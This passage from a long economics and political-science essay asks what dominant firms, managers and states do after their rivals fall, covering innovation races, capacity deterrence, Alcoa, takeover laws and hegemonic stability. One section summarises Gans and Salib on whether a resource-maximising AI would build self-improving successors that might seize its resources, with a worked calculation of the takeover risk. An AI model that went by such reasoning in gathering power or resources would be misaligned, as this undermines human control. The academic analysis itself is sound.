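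A simplified calculation shows how this fits with the other two results. If the monopolist does not get the invention, there is some chance that the newcomer will. Otherwise nobody does, and the monopolist goes on earning 400. The invention is therefore worth the monopolist's profit with it, minus 400 times the chance that nobody else would have found it:

| Chance that the newcomer would otherwise get it | Worth to monopolist, cost cut to 50 | Worth to newcomer, cost cut to 50 | Worth to monopolist, cost cut to 10 | Worth to newcomer, cost cut to 10 |
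|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 400 | 1,625 | 2,025 |
| 25 percent | 325 | 400 | 1,725 | 2,025 |
| 50 percent | 425 | 400 | 1,825 | 2,025 |
| 100 percent | 625 | 400 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The top row shows Arrow's safe monopolist, and the bottom row shows Gilbert and Newbery's threatened one. The monopolist gains more than the newcomer from the smaller invention once the newcomer's chance of making it passes about 44 percent, but never gains more than the newcomer from the larger one. A dominant firm should therefore be hardest to beat at modest improvements that somebody else is likely to make soon, and easiest to beat at large ones that seem far off.

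The table takes the newcomer's chance as given, but outsiders may respond to what the monopolist does. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, considers a race that anyone can join, in which the leader commits to a level of research first. Outsiders then keep joining until another project would not be worth its cost. If the leader does less research, more outsiders join, so holding back does not prolong its old profit. Etro concludes that the leader has more reason to invest than any outsider, and that a lasting monopoly may be a sign of open competition in research.

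Past work can also matter. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that the outcome depends on whether a follower can leapfrog the leader. If it can't, Gilbert explains, the follower may as well give up, and the leader can act like the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to keep blocking the others' wind. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003), where knowledge builds up but discovery stays uncertain, a leader often eases off and relies on what it already knows while the follower works harder to catch up.

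*Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that most models still treat research as a single race or decision. In its model, firms learn from one uncertain project after another, which is closer to how a dominant firm decides whether to continue.

### Building more than the market needs

A dominant firm can use factories, like patents, to keep rivals out. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent could discourage entry by building more capacity than it would otherwise want. In 1980 Avinash Dixit worked out when a newcomer should believe the incumbent's threat to use that capacity.

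Suppose that each unit costs 60 to make and that a newcomer must spend 25 to enter. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would build capacity for 20 units, sell them at 80 and earn 400. If it built the same capacity here, the newcomer would enter, sell 10 units at 70 and earn 100 before its entry cost, and the monopolist's profit would fall to 200. If the monopolist instead builds capacity for 30 units, the newcomer can earn at most 25, by selling 5 units. That only just covers its entry cost, so it has no reason to enter, and the monopolist sells its 30 units at 70 and earns 300.

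The newcomer also has to believe that the monopolist would keep selling 30 units after the newcomer arrived. Dixit argued that money already spent on a plant no longer affects how much a firm produces if the money can't be recovered. If 40 of the 60 per unit went into the plant and running it costs only 20 per unit, the monopolist would still run it at full capacity. But if the monopolist could get the 40 back by closing part of the plant, it would cut production, and the newcomer could ignore the threat.

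Baumol's revenue-seeking managers chose the same price and output, but here the shareholders themselves want the extra output. An observer could not tell empire building from deterrence by the firm's price, sales and profit alone.

A threat of entry does not always make a firm build more. In a growing market, demand will eventually be large enough for a newcomer whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent can only delay entry. *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) models a market like this in which each firm can expand once. The threatened incumbent expands earlier than a safe monopolist would, so at first it appears to have the stronger drive to accumulate. But it adds less capacity than the monopolist eventually does, because it builds while demand is still small.

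There is little evidence that firms overbuild on purpose. Marvin Lieberman studied 38 chemical products in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) and found that incumbents rarely built spare plant to keep others out. *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents* (2012) looks for deterrence by drug makers whose patents are about to expire. Very small markets attract no copies, so firms there have no one to deter, and firms in very large markets have little hope of deterring anyone. Deterrence should therefore show up in medium-sized markets. Firms in those markets advertised less than firms in the others. Advertising a drug also helps to sell copies of it, so these firms seem to have defended themselves by spending less.

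### Alcoa

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, is the classic case of a dominant firm that kept building. Patents protected it until 1909. It also had agreements with foreign producers that restricted their sales in the United States, and contracts in which power companies promised not to supply other aluminium makers. In 1912 Alcoa consented to a court order that ended several of these arrangements. Other American firms were then free to compete, but nobody else in the country produced new aluminium for the next 28 years.

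Alcoa kept expanding when it had no present rivals, so their absence is not enough to make a firm relax. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, the judgment that found Alcoa guilty of monopolisation, Hand (1945) recorded that its American output rose from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934, almost 10 percent a year. It went from two plants to five. One or two firms tried to enter and failed. Hand wrote that nothing forced Alcoa to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field".

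That growth does not prove that Alcoa was building to keep others out. The aluminium industry was young, Alcoa kept finding new uses for the metal, and even a monopolist with no fear of entry would have expanded as demand grew. Hand didn't have to separate the two motives because, in his view, a firm that always had new capacity ready for the next customer excluded newcomers whether or not it meant to.

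Alcoa also faced competition from foreign producers, which sold in the United States at close to its prices. Hand found it hard not to conclude that the threat of more imports limited how high Alcoa's prices could go. Over half a century, Alcoa had earned only about 10 percent a year on its capital.

Alcoa's other competition was scrap from its own metal. Kettles, pistons and crank cases were scrapped after 5 to 25 years, and about seventeen companies melted them down and sold the metal to many of Alcoa's buyers. If scrap is counted, Alcoa had about 64 percent of the market rather than over 90. Hand excluded scrap, reasoning that Alcoa had once controlled that metal too and had good reason to consider its return when deciding how much to make.

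People who believe that rivalry creates the drive often quote this judgment's line that "immunity from competition is a narcotic, and rivalry is a stimulant". But Hand attributed the belief to "many people" rather than to himself, and the company he described was not complacent. He also had limited enthusiasm for the law. *Learned Hand, Alcoa, and the Reluctant Application of the Sherman Act* quotes a memo from five weeks earlier in which he told his colleagues "I don't think much of that way", referring to the American practice of forbidding monopolies outright.

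### Firms with more and less competition

Nobody can know what Alcoa would have done with an American rival. Economists try to get around this problem by comparing many industries, or by fitting a model to one industry and then removing a firm from the model.

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) followed 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profits as a share of sales, treating lower profits as a sign of more competition. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower on both sides, a pattern known as the inverted U.

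Their preferred estimates put the peak in patenting where profits, after the cost of capital, are about 5 percent of sales. They imply about a third fewer patents at 10 percent and over 40 percent fewer at zero. To check that innovation was not driving profits, the researchers used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation. The relationship kept the same shape. It was similar when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

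Their explanation is that competition has opposite effects on different firms. Two firms with equally good technology earn little while they compete with each other, so each has a lot to gain from getting ahead. A firm that has fallen behind earns little anyway, and fierce competition lowers what it could earn by catching up. The left side of the curve supports the view that rivalry creates the drive. But the measure of competition is an industry's average profit margin, and an industry with comfortable margins is still very different from one with a single firm.

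Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake came closer to that extreme in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020). They studied the hard disk drive industry, where mergers and exits reduced the number of firms from about a dozen to three in 20 years. Using a model in which firms decide each period whether to innovate, merge or leave, they estimated that innovation rises as the number of firms goes from one to about three and then levels off. Most of the consolidation therefore did little harm to innovation, but losing the last rivals would have done much more.

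In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) reached a different answer for computer processors. From 1993 to 2004, Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. Goettler and Gordon built a model from estimates of what buyers wanted and how well each firm turned research into faster chips, then ran it without AMD. In the simulation, Intel's prices rose by 50 percent and buyers lost $12 billion a year, but chips improved 4.2 percent faster than with both firms in the market.

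The reason is that Intel would still have had to compete with its own old chips. Processors don't wear out, and 82 percent of computers sold in 2004 replaced an existing one. Without AMD, Intel would soon have had few customers if it stopped improving its chips, and it could have charged more for each improvement. If many more people had been buying their first computer, the model's monopolist would have innovated more slowly than the two firms together. The effect of competition also reversed when the researchers ignored durability.

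Microsoft's decisions in the early 2000s fit the same pattern. It gave its browser away, so a better version brought in no upgrade sales. It had to sell the next version of Windows to people who already owned an earlier one, and many of the browser engineers moved to Windows.

Both studies removed firms from a model of an industry that still had several, so neither observed a real monopoly. Both also assumed that managers make the most of whatever position the firm is in. The studies suggest that losing the last competitor matters less to a firm that has to win its own customers back. A firm that sells something people use up, or collects payment whether or not it improves, does not face this pressure.

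### Spending that only keeps others out

The 4.2 percent figure measures improvements in chips, but Intel also spent money to make it harder for computer makers to buy from AMD. It gave them rebates and subsidies that depended on how much they bought from Intel, and sometimes on how much they bought from AMD. Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky (2017) found that computer makers under these restrictions adopted AMD's chips more slowly. In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims over its conduct.

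Spending of this kind has only security value, so it should stop when there is nobody left to exclude, whereas spending on a faster chip would make sense even for a firm with no rivals. An "investment" total that combines the two can rise while products get no better. But the two kinds of spending can also affect each other. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, chips improved fastest when Intel shut AMD out of half the market, and buyers were best off when it shut AMD out of 40 percent.

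A dominant firm can also keep out a potential rival by buying it, and the purchase can end the rival's invention. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed drug projects after a larger company bought the firm developing them. If the buyer already sold a drug that the project would have competed with, the project was about 23 percent less likely to continue than projects whose buyers had no such drug. The difference was largest when the buyer faced little competition or its own patent had years to run, as the replacement effect predicts. The researchers estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end the project. Such purchases were unusually common just below the size at which companies had to report a deal to the competition authorities.

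Most acquisitions were therefore not of this kind. The exceptions make the dominant firm larger on paper while reducing total output. They also show how preemption can restore the quiet market Arrow described, because a firm that has bought the rival threatening it returns to the situation in the top row of the table.

Control over customers can also keep potential rivals away, even when they have access to the dominant firm's technology, as the case of the American telephone company Bell shows. To settle an antitrust suit in 1956, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents royalty-free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), compared later patents that built on Bell's with those that built on similar patents owned by others. Outside telecommunications, other inventors made much more use of Bell's work, and the effect lasted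 for years, but the study found no effect within telecommunications. Bell still controlled the network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so an outsider with a better telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to.

Restraining a dominant firm could in principle discourage invention, since newcomers hope to become dominant themselves. Microsoft made this argument in its own defence. Segal and Whinston (2007), in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries*, worked out when it holds. Suppose a rule shifts 10 units of profit from the incumbent to the newcomer in the year of entry. A newcomer gains 10 at once and loses 10 when another firm displaces it. If that happens five years later and the newcomer values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, the loss is worth about 6 at the time of entry, so the rule makes entering more attractive.

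The net effect can reverse if the rule also reduces the two firms' combined profit. Segal and Whinston found less of a conflict for limits on conduct meant to deter rivals' research. In a range of settings, such limits raise innovation because they raise the profits of both newcomers and continuing incumbents at any given rate of innovation. An incumbent gives up some profit to discourage challengers, and it keeps that profit if the rule prevents it from doing so.

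### Rivals of the winner's own making

An agent that had beaten every outside rival could still create a new one. Large organisations and empires grow by giving resources to subordinates, who may keep them for themselves. The economist Joshua Gans thought this danger might also restrain an AI.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts with a model in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI that wants paperclips has no strength at first but can use resources to gain it. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything.

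Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by setting up other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Such an AI would become stronger than its maker and would seek every resource to become stronger still. A clever paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch it on. The paperclip AI would still set up AIs to research better ways of making paperclips, since those could not take anything from it, and it would have to trade for its metal.

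Gans argues that the AI could not rely on telling the specialist to hand over what it gathers and then stop, because the specialist could never be sure that its work was finished. Like the agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it would have a reason to continue, using metal that its maker wanted. He accepts that his conclusion would fail if an AI could improve itself directly and still keep its original goals, and he leaves open whether that is possible.

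In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. He argues that even an AI that retrained itself could end up with goals it would have rejected beforehand. Suppose training rewarded an AI for making paperclips, and it learned to value bending metal. Its improved successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider this a waste of metal.

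An AI that copies itself could still create competitors if each copy wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself. Salib thinks running on faster hardware would be safer, although even that could change how an AI behaves. An AI would have no reason to hold back from improving itself if it had learned to pass on its goals reliably, or if it were too naive to see the danger.

Salib also considers AIs that fear self-improvement but do it anyway because others might get ahead. He expects them to be better than people at agreeing to stop. A lone AI would not need an agreement, so his argument for restraint is stronger for an AI without rivals than for one with them.

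Gans gets his result by assuming that the loss of control is certain. Suppose instead that an AI holds 10 units of metal, that a specialist would gather another 100, and that the AI loses everything if the specialist turns on it. An AI that wants the most metal on average should take the risk if its chance of keeping control is above 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. An AI that already holds 1,000 units would need a chance of more than about 91 percent for the same gain. A dominant AI would therefore have more reason to be careful than a weak one, unless far more remained to be taken than it already held, as would be true of an AI that controlled one planet and could reach the stars.

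## What managers do when no one can discipline them

The economist John Hicks thought managers would take things easy once their firm had bought, blocked or outlasted its potential rivals. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," he wrote in 1935. Baumol, Williamson and Marris later expected managers in this position to enlarge the firm or its staff.

The two predictions differ on whether managers privately benefit from each extra unit. An empire builder enjoys it, but a manager who wants a quiet life may find it a nuisance, because somebody has to plan it, staff it and settle the arguments about it. In the earlier numerical example, an agent without rivals holds 9 units if its managers don't care either way, 11 if they gain 2 from every unit, and 7 if they lose 2 from every unit.

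Comparing closely supervised managers with others can't isolate the effect of supervision, because their firms differ in other ways too. For example, a board may adopt strong takeover defences because it expects bad results. A better test would use an event that freed some managers from supervision and not others, for reasons unrelated to how their firms were doing.

### Laws against hostile takeovers

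In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes by buying shares directly from shareholders and then usually replaces the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed *business combination laws* to make this harder. Under these laws, a buyer whose stake passed a certain size without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or buying its assets. Many buyers in the 1980s borrowed heavily and planned to repay the loans by selling parts of the company, so the delay made takeovers hard to finance.

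Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Two factories in New York could face the same local economy while one belonged to a Delaware company and the other to a California company. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first factory's managers gained protection from takeovers. Usually a single company that feared a takeover had lobbied for the law, so the law had little to do with the prospects of most other companies in the state. Executives of the Greyhound company had all but written Arizona's law, which people called the "Greyhound Bill."

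Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to find out what managers want. They followed the manufacturing plants of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995 and used separate records for head offices.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | $7.60 | up about 1 percent |
| Wages in head offices and similar units | – | up about 4 percent |
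| Chance that a firm closes or sells a plant in a given year | 9 percent | down about 2 points |
| Chance that a plant is new to the firm in a given year | 6.5 percent | down about 2 points |
| Return on capital | 21 percent | down about 0.8 points |

Productivity also fell, by a little over one place in a ranking of 100 plants in the same industry. The drop was largest two or more years after the law, so it doesn't look like a temporary disruption. Firms both shed and added fewer plants, so their total number of plants, employment and output did not change significantly. Capital spending did not change significantly either.

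Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. A manager who closes a plant has to lay people off and perhaps fight a union, while one who opens a plant has to find a good project and may upset the balance of power among executives. Paying higher wages may help managers avoid conflict with workers. The main exception was the head office, where staff numbers rose by roughly a tenth. That fits Williamson's prediction that managers like having a large staff, but the increase is small for empire building.

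The rise in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant when Bertrand and Mullainathan compared only states that eventually passed a law. The fall in return on capital nearly vanished when they let plants of different sizes follow different trends. The results for plants opening and closing held up in both tests.

### Where competition is weak

If competition also disciplines managers, protection from takeovers should do the most harm where competition is weak. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested this on nearly 11,000 companies. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. The most concentrated fifth of their sample averaged 0.48, and the least concentrated fifth averaged 0.07, about the same as fifteen equal firms.

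After the laws, operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth, a large drop given that the average for all firms was 7.4 percent. It fell by only 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Pressure from either competitors or potential buyers of the company seems to have been enough to prevent most of the damage.

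Giroud and Mueller also looked for signs of empire building but found no change in capital spending, asset growth, or the number and value of acquisitions, even in concentrated industries. In those industries, wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose, as one would expect if managers had stopped haggling with unions, suppliers and their own departments. The wage figures are less reliable because only a few companies reported them.

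Lax management may also attract buyers. After the laws passed, takeovers became rarer in competitive industries but did not fall significantly in concentrated ones. Giroud and Mueller suggest that the laws made takeovers more expensive everywhere, but that worse management in concentrated industries gave buyers more to gain. If so, the threat of a takeover limits how lax a monopolist's managers can be, unless their company is impossible to buy.

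### Growing out of caution

A manager may also want safety and work hard to get it. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager's job, and often much of their wealth, usually depends on one firm. Buying an unrelated business with steady earnings makes that firm less likely to fail, even if shareholders would have done better without the purchase.

Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it Safe?* (2014) found this pattern after the same state laws. Protected companies held 13 percent more cash, their share prices fluctuated about 5 percent less, and they made 27 percent more acquisitions. Two-thirds of the additional acquisitions were in industries new to the buyer. The buyer's shares fell an average of 1.2 percent when it announced one of these deals, but managers who bought more companies were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

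These managers could keep buying companies because the laws hindered only hostile takeovers of companies in the state, not friendly deals. Gormley and Matsa think earlier studies missed the increase because of how those studies adjusted for conditions in each state and industry, and because they controlled for company characteristics that the laws could have changed.

The purchases made the firms larger, as empire building would. To tell the motives apart, Gormley and Matsa checked which firms were buying. Under Jensen's theory of free cash flow, empire builders should have plenty of cash and little debt. Instead, diversifying purchases rose by 30 percent among firms with above-average debt and by about 25 percent among those with below-average cash flow, while other firms did not buy more. The increase also came from firms whose managers owned larger stakes, and it was strongest where the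 chief executive was under 55 and had more of a career left to protect.

Firms that had little debt, or whose managers held few shares, tended to become less profitable instead, which looks more like managers choosing a quiet life. A dominant firm with high profits and little debt resembles these firms more than it resembles those that bought other companies out of caution. If Gormley and Matsa are right, its managers have less reason to expand for safety than managers of a firm in danger.

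### Managers with money to spend

Managers need money to expand, and the takeover laws did not provide it. The oil companies Jensen studied had plenty, and spent much of it on unprofitable exploration and on buying businesses outside oil. He counts those acquisitions among the least successful of the decade, partly because the minerals industry collapsed after Sohio, Arco and Amoco had each bought a mining company.

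Some of this spending may have come from managers' wish for a quiet life. Jensen points out that cutting projects threatens the careers of the people working on them, so they resist, and the cuts often don't happen without a crisis. In a company that already employs many geologists, the easiest thing is to keep drilling. A manager who avoids trouble may therefore stop opening plants in one industry and keep expanding in another. But buying a mining company takes effort, so inertia explains the drilling better than the acquisitions.

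Oil company managers stopped expanding only when someone else could take control of their companies. Takeovers and the threat of them eventually created a crisis that led the companies to merge, take on debt, pay out cash and cut exploration. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three of the mergers alone.

Higher oil prices also made some drilling more attractive, so the oil industry is not a clean test of what managers do with spare money. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) looked for cases in which a company received money and nothing else changed. They found 11 American firms that had won or settled lawsuits, mostly about products they no longer made or practices that had ended. After legal fees and taxes, the typical award equalled 22 percent of the firm's assets. Investors valued the typical firm at about half the book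 value of its assets, which suggests that it had few good projects and should have paid the money out.

After receiving its award, the typical firm did not raise its dividend, and it spent only 6 percent of the money on extra investment in plant and equipment. Eight of the 11 firms bought other businesses, often for more than the award. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC, a uranium company, went into pilot training and turbine repairs. Most of the firms also borrowed more. The typical firm's three top executives received extra pay worth 16 percent of the award over the next few years.

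The purchases did not go well. Within two years, DASA had got rid of two of the three businesses it bought. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that after three years the typical firm was worth $31 million less than if it had put its research, investment and acquisition money into an account earning 10 percent.

Several of these managers used the money to close failing businesses, hard work that the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had tended to put off. UNC shut down operations that made up more than 65 percent of its assets while it was buying others. The environmental clean-up alone took about half its award.

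Besides ambition, fear of a takeover could also explain the acquisitions. The three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. A company with a lot of cash attracts buyers, and spending the cash on oil wells and debt collection makes it less attractive. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers were mainly trying to keep their firms independent, with themselves in charge. If they were right, managers expanded because they feared a takeover, and they would have had less reason to expand if nobody could have bought their firms.

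Eleven firms are too few to support strong conclusions, and most of these were struggling. Four had sued the telephone company AT&T for shutting them out of its markets, so they were victims of a dominant firm.

### Whether the laws protected anybody

The studies of takeover laws have larger samples, but they assume the laws made managers safer from takeover. Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, argue that the laws added almost no protection because most firms already had a better defence, the *poison pill*. The pill lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer get new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a threshold.

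A poison pill lets every shareholder except a raider buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a firm has 100 shares worth $10 each and a raider buys 20. If the other shareholders buy one new share at half price for each of the 80 they hold, the firm has 180 shares worth about $7.80 each. The raider's stake falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, and its value from $200 to about $156. A board can adopt a pill quickly and without a shareholder vote, so it can wait until a raider appears. Delaware, the legal home of about half of publicly traded American companies, had established that pills were legal by 1986, about two years before it passed its takeover law. Courts in several other states rejected the most effective type of pill. But in the few hostile bids for firms that were protected by a state takeover law but could not use a pill, the law did not stop the takeover.

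Catan and Kahan reran three finance studies and found that the results disappeared after corrections. The studies were about managers' share ownership, company debt and bond prices, so rerunning them does not directly test Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on wages and plants.

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, raise a different problem. Studies that start in 1976 count some of the best-protected years as unprotected, because 38 states had very strict earlier takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. They retested the later laws' effect on seven outcomes, including profitability, capital spending and cash holdings. Once they allowed for the earlier laws, court rulings and firms' own defences, four of the seven effects were no longer statistically significant. For five outcomes, the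 effect came mainly from firms that had lobbied for the laws, whose managers may have been unusual to begin with.

The earlier laws cannot explain all of Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings, because they got similar results using only data from 1987 to 1995. That check doesn't resolve the objection about poison pills. If the laws mattered mainly to firms without a reliable pill, their effects should also be larger outside Delaware, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found effects of about the same size there. Karpoff and Wittry still think the laws are useful for research if economists account for the legal details.

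However, Baker's *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?* (2021) found no reliable effect of these laws on common measures of what firms do. It used newer methods that avoid a problem with the usual one. States passed their laws in different years, and the usual method partly compares firms in states that have just passed a law with firms in states that passed one earlier. Suppose a law costs firms 2 points of profit at first and they recover 1 point the following year. If one state passes its law a year after another, its firms lose 2 points while the comparison firms gain 1, so the law appears to have cost 3. If the damage grew over time, the same comparison would make it look too small.

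This criticism weakens the case against empire building as much as the case for the quiet life. If the laws did not make managers safer, firms' lack of growth afterwards is not evidence of what safe managers want. Gormley and Matsa controlled for some of the legal details that Karpoff and Wittry emphasise, but their results still depend on the same laws.

Giroud and Mueller found that when newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell by about 0.5 percent in more concentrated industries and by an insignificant amount elsewhere. This finding is harder to dismiss, because slow changes in the comparison group could hardly have produced a fall measured over days. Investors evidently thought the laws would matter, although they may have worried less about lazy managers than about losing the high price a raider might have offered them.

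Studies that don't involve the laws also link weak competition to slack. Giroud and Mueller cite Nickell (1996), who found that productivity grew faster in British manufacturing firms facing more competition, and Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), who found that bad management practices were more common where competition was weak. Neither result proves that managers were slacking, because firms with more competitors also have, for example, more firms to learn from. Still, the claim that managers become less efficient without competition has broader support than the claim that they stop expanding.

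### From losing buyers to losing rivals

A firm that defeats its last competitor loses one source of discipline and usually also earns more, so its managers have both more freedom and more to spend. A state law may stop a raider, but it doesn't remove competitors or raise the firm's income, and a windfall brings in money without removing raiders or competitors. Firms in Giroud and Mueller's concentrated industries came closest to combining freedom with money, because they were already more profitable when states passed the laws. Their managers apparently let costs rise and did not expand, but most of these firms still had at least one competitor.

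The managers in these studies were also mostly employees. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite a sample of large companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the firm. Such a manager may reasonably see a new plant as extra work for other people's benefit. A founder who started a company to cure a disease or build a superintelligence may see the plant as progress towards that goal, which gives it use value as well as private benefit. The end of competition could give such a founder a chance to pursue the goal faster, and a quiet life would mean giving the goal up.

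## What dominant states did after their rivals fell

In a few cases, a state's last great rival fell. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and for long periods a single dynasty ruled nearly all of China. Other states remained in each case, but we can still look at what each winner did with its army, taxes and neighbours.

### Who pays for order

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilizing the world economy. Before 1914, Britain had kept its market open to foreign goods in bad times, lent abroad and supplied cash during financial panics. By 1929 Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling to take over. The political scientist Robert Keohane later gave the name *hegemonic stability theory* to the general idea that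 an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state to run it.

Suppose that patrols to keep the sea lanes safe cost 100 a year and bring 300 in benefits, divided among countries in proportion to their trade. If ten countries trade equally, each gains 30, so none will pay 100 on its own. But a country with half the trade, like Kindleberger's leader, gains 150, so it will pay the whole bill and still come out 50 ahead.

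Gilpin took a harsher view of the same leader. He thought dominant states provide security and enforce property rights in exchange for revenue, under rules that suit themselves. In the example, if the leader had the only large navy, it could make the other countries pay the full 100. They would still be 50 better off than without patrols, and the leader would gain 150 instead of 50. If it charged them 150, it would gain 200 and they would gain nothing.

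The sea lanes are equally safe under Kindleberger's leader and Gilpin's, but the two have different reasons to want more power. Kindleberger's leader needs enough to keep order, and any more would be an expense. Gilpin's leader earns income from its power, so it may want more whether or not it has a rival.

Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), objected that we cannot assume other states benefit from a leader that can coerce them. He also denied that order needs a single leader. Three countries with 20 percent of the trade each would gain 60 apiece from the patrols, more than the roughly 33 each would pay if they split the bill. A leader's decline might even make the others more willing to cooperate, because they could no longer rely on it to pay. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the dominant state that built them, because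 they help governments see who is keeping their promises and are easier to maintain than to create.

These criticisms concern whether the world needs a hegemon, not what a hegemon does once its rival is gone. Ikenberry and colleagues set out two opposite predictions. A state without an equal might supply more order, since it can now shape the whole world instead of half of it. Or it might supply less, since nobody threatens it and it can force burdens onto others. In the same collection, Michael Mastanduno found that American economic policy did both. He also noted that the United States lost some leverage when the Soviet Union collapsed, because allies that no longer needed its protection had less reason to give way in economic disputes.

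In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) describes President Trump's use of American power as a strategy of extracting "concessions, tribute, and displays of deference" from allies as well as adversaries in pursuit of short-term gains (quoted in Foreign Affairs' *America the Predatory Hegemon*, 2026). According to *How Trump Wields American Power*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the essay, Walt contrasts this with the decades after 1945, when the United States often used its dominance to build institutions and strengthen alliances.

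By Walt's account, the United States turned from providing order to collecting tribute under one president, decades after the Soviet collapse and while China was growing stronger. If losing a rival had caused the change, it should have come in the 1990s. The timing better fits Olson's argument about insecure rulers, since a state that expects to lose its position has less reason to protect its future income. But the change may simply reflect who won the election.

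### Victors who limit themselves

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a more hopeful account of what winners do. It compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, then considers the end of the Cold War. A victor can dominate the other states, withdraw, or try to make its advantage last. Because it knows its lead will shrink, it may accept limits on its power now if weaker states accept rules that will still favour it later.

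Suppose a victor that dominates can take 80 units a year for ten years, then only 30 a year for the next twenty because other states have caught up, for a total of 1,400. If it instead agrees to rules that give it 60 a year for all thirty years, it gets 1,800. But a less patient victor, one that values each year's gains at 90 percent of the previous year's, would do slightly better by dominating.

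A victor that limits itself in this way can restrain its use of power without becoming smaller or poorer, and it does so partly to keep more of that power. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make promises of restraint more believable, because foreigners can watch their politics and lobby their officials. After 1945 the United States joined the United Nations and NATO and accepted some limits on its own actions in both.

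But the United States still had a rival at the time. The Soviet Union gave it a strong reason to treat its allies well, and the victors of 1815 also faced other great powers. Of these victors, only the United States after 1991 had no equal. It kept the institutions and enlarged several of them. Ikenberry sees this as more self-binding, whereas Waltz saw the enlargement of NATO as unchecked expansion. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq even though France, Russia and China opposed authorising it at the United Nations. The institutions may have worsened the consequences of that decision for the United States, but they did not prevent it.

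### Stopping anyone from catching up

The political scientist John Mearsheimer expects a dominant state to be satisfied with its position but still very active. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he argues that no state can rule the world, because distant great powers are too hard to conquer, especially across oceans, so the most a state can achieve is to dominate its own region. He thinks only the United States has managed this in modern times.

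Once a state dominates its own region, it tries to stop other great powers from dominating theirs. The United States can send forces all over the world partly because it has no dangerous enemies nearby. A state that dominated Asia or Europe would be equally free to interfere in the Americas. The United States therefore prefers each of those regions to have at least two great powers that have to worry about each other. By Mearsheimer's count, it helped to defeat four attempts at regional dominance in the twentieth century, two by Germany and one each by Japan and the Soviet Union.

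In his account, power still matters for a state's security after victory, but the winner gains little from adding territory and a great deal from preventing other states from expanding.

Mearsheimer's best evidence is the draft Defense Planning Guidance of 1992, which Jervis took as a sign of a conservative policy. Pentagon officials wrote it within months of the Soviet collapse, and its first objective was "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival". The draft was leaked to *The New York Times*, and the Pentagon toned it down after an outcry. Mearsheimer finds the same aim in President Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002. American officials were evidently planning against potential rivals even when they had no current one.

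US policy toward China is harder to reconcile with Mearsheimer's theory. Monteiro (2013), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argues that American accommodation made China's rapid economic rise possible. A state determined to prevent any peer from emerging would have tried to slow that growth much earlier. Mearsheimer considers the policy a terrible mistake, and he may be right, but for about 25 years the dominant state did not behave as he says dominant states do.

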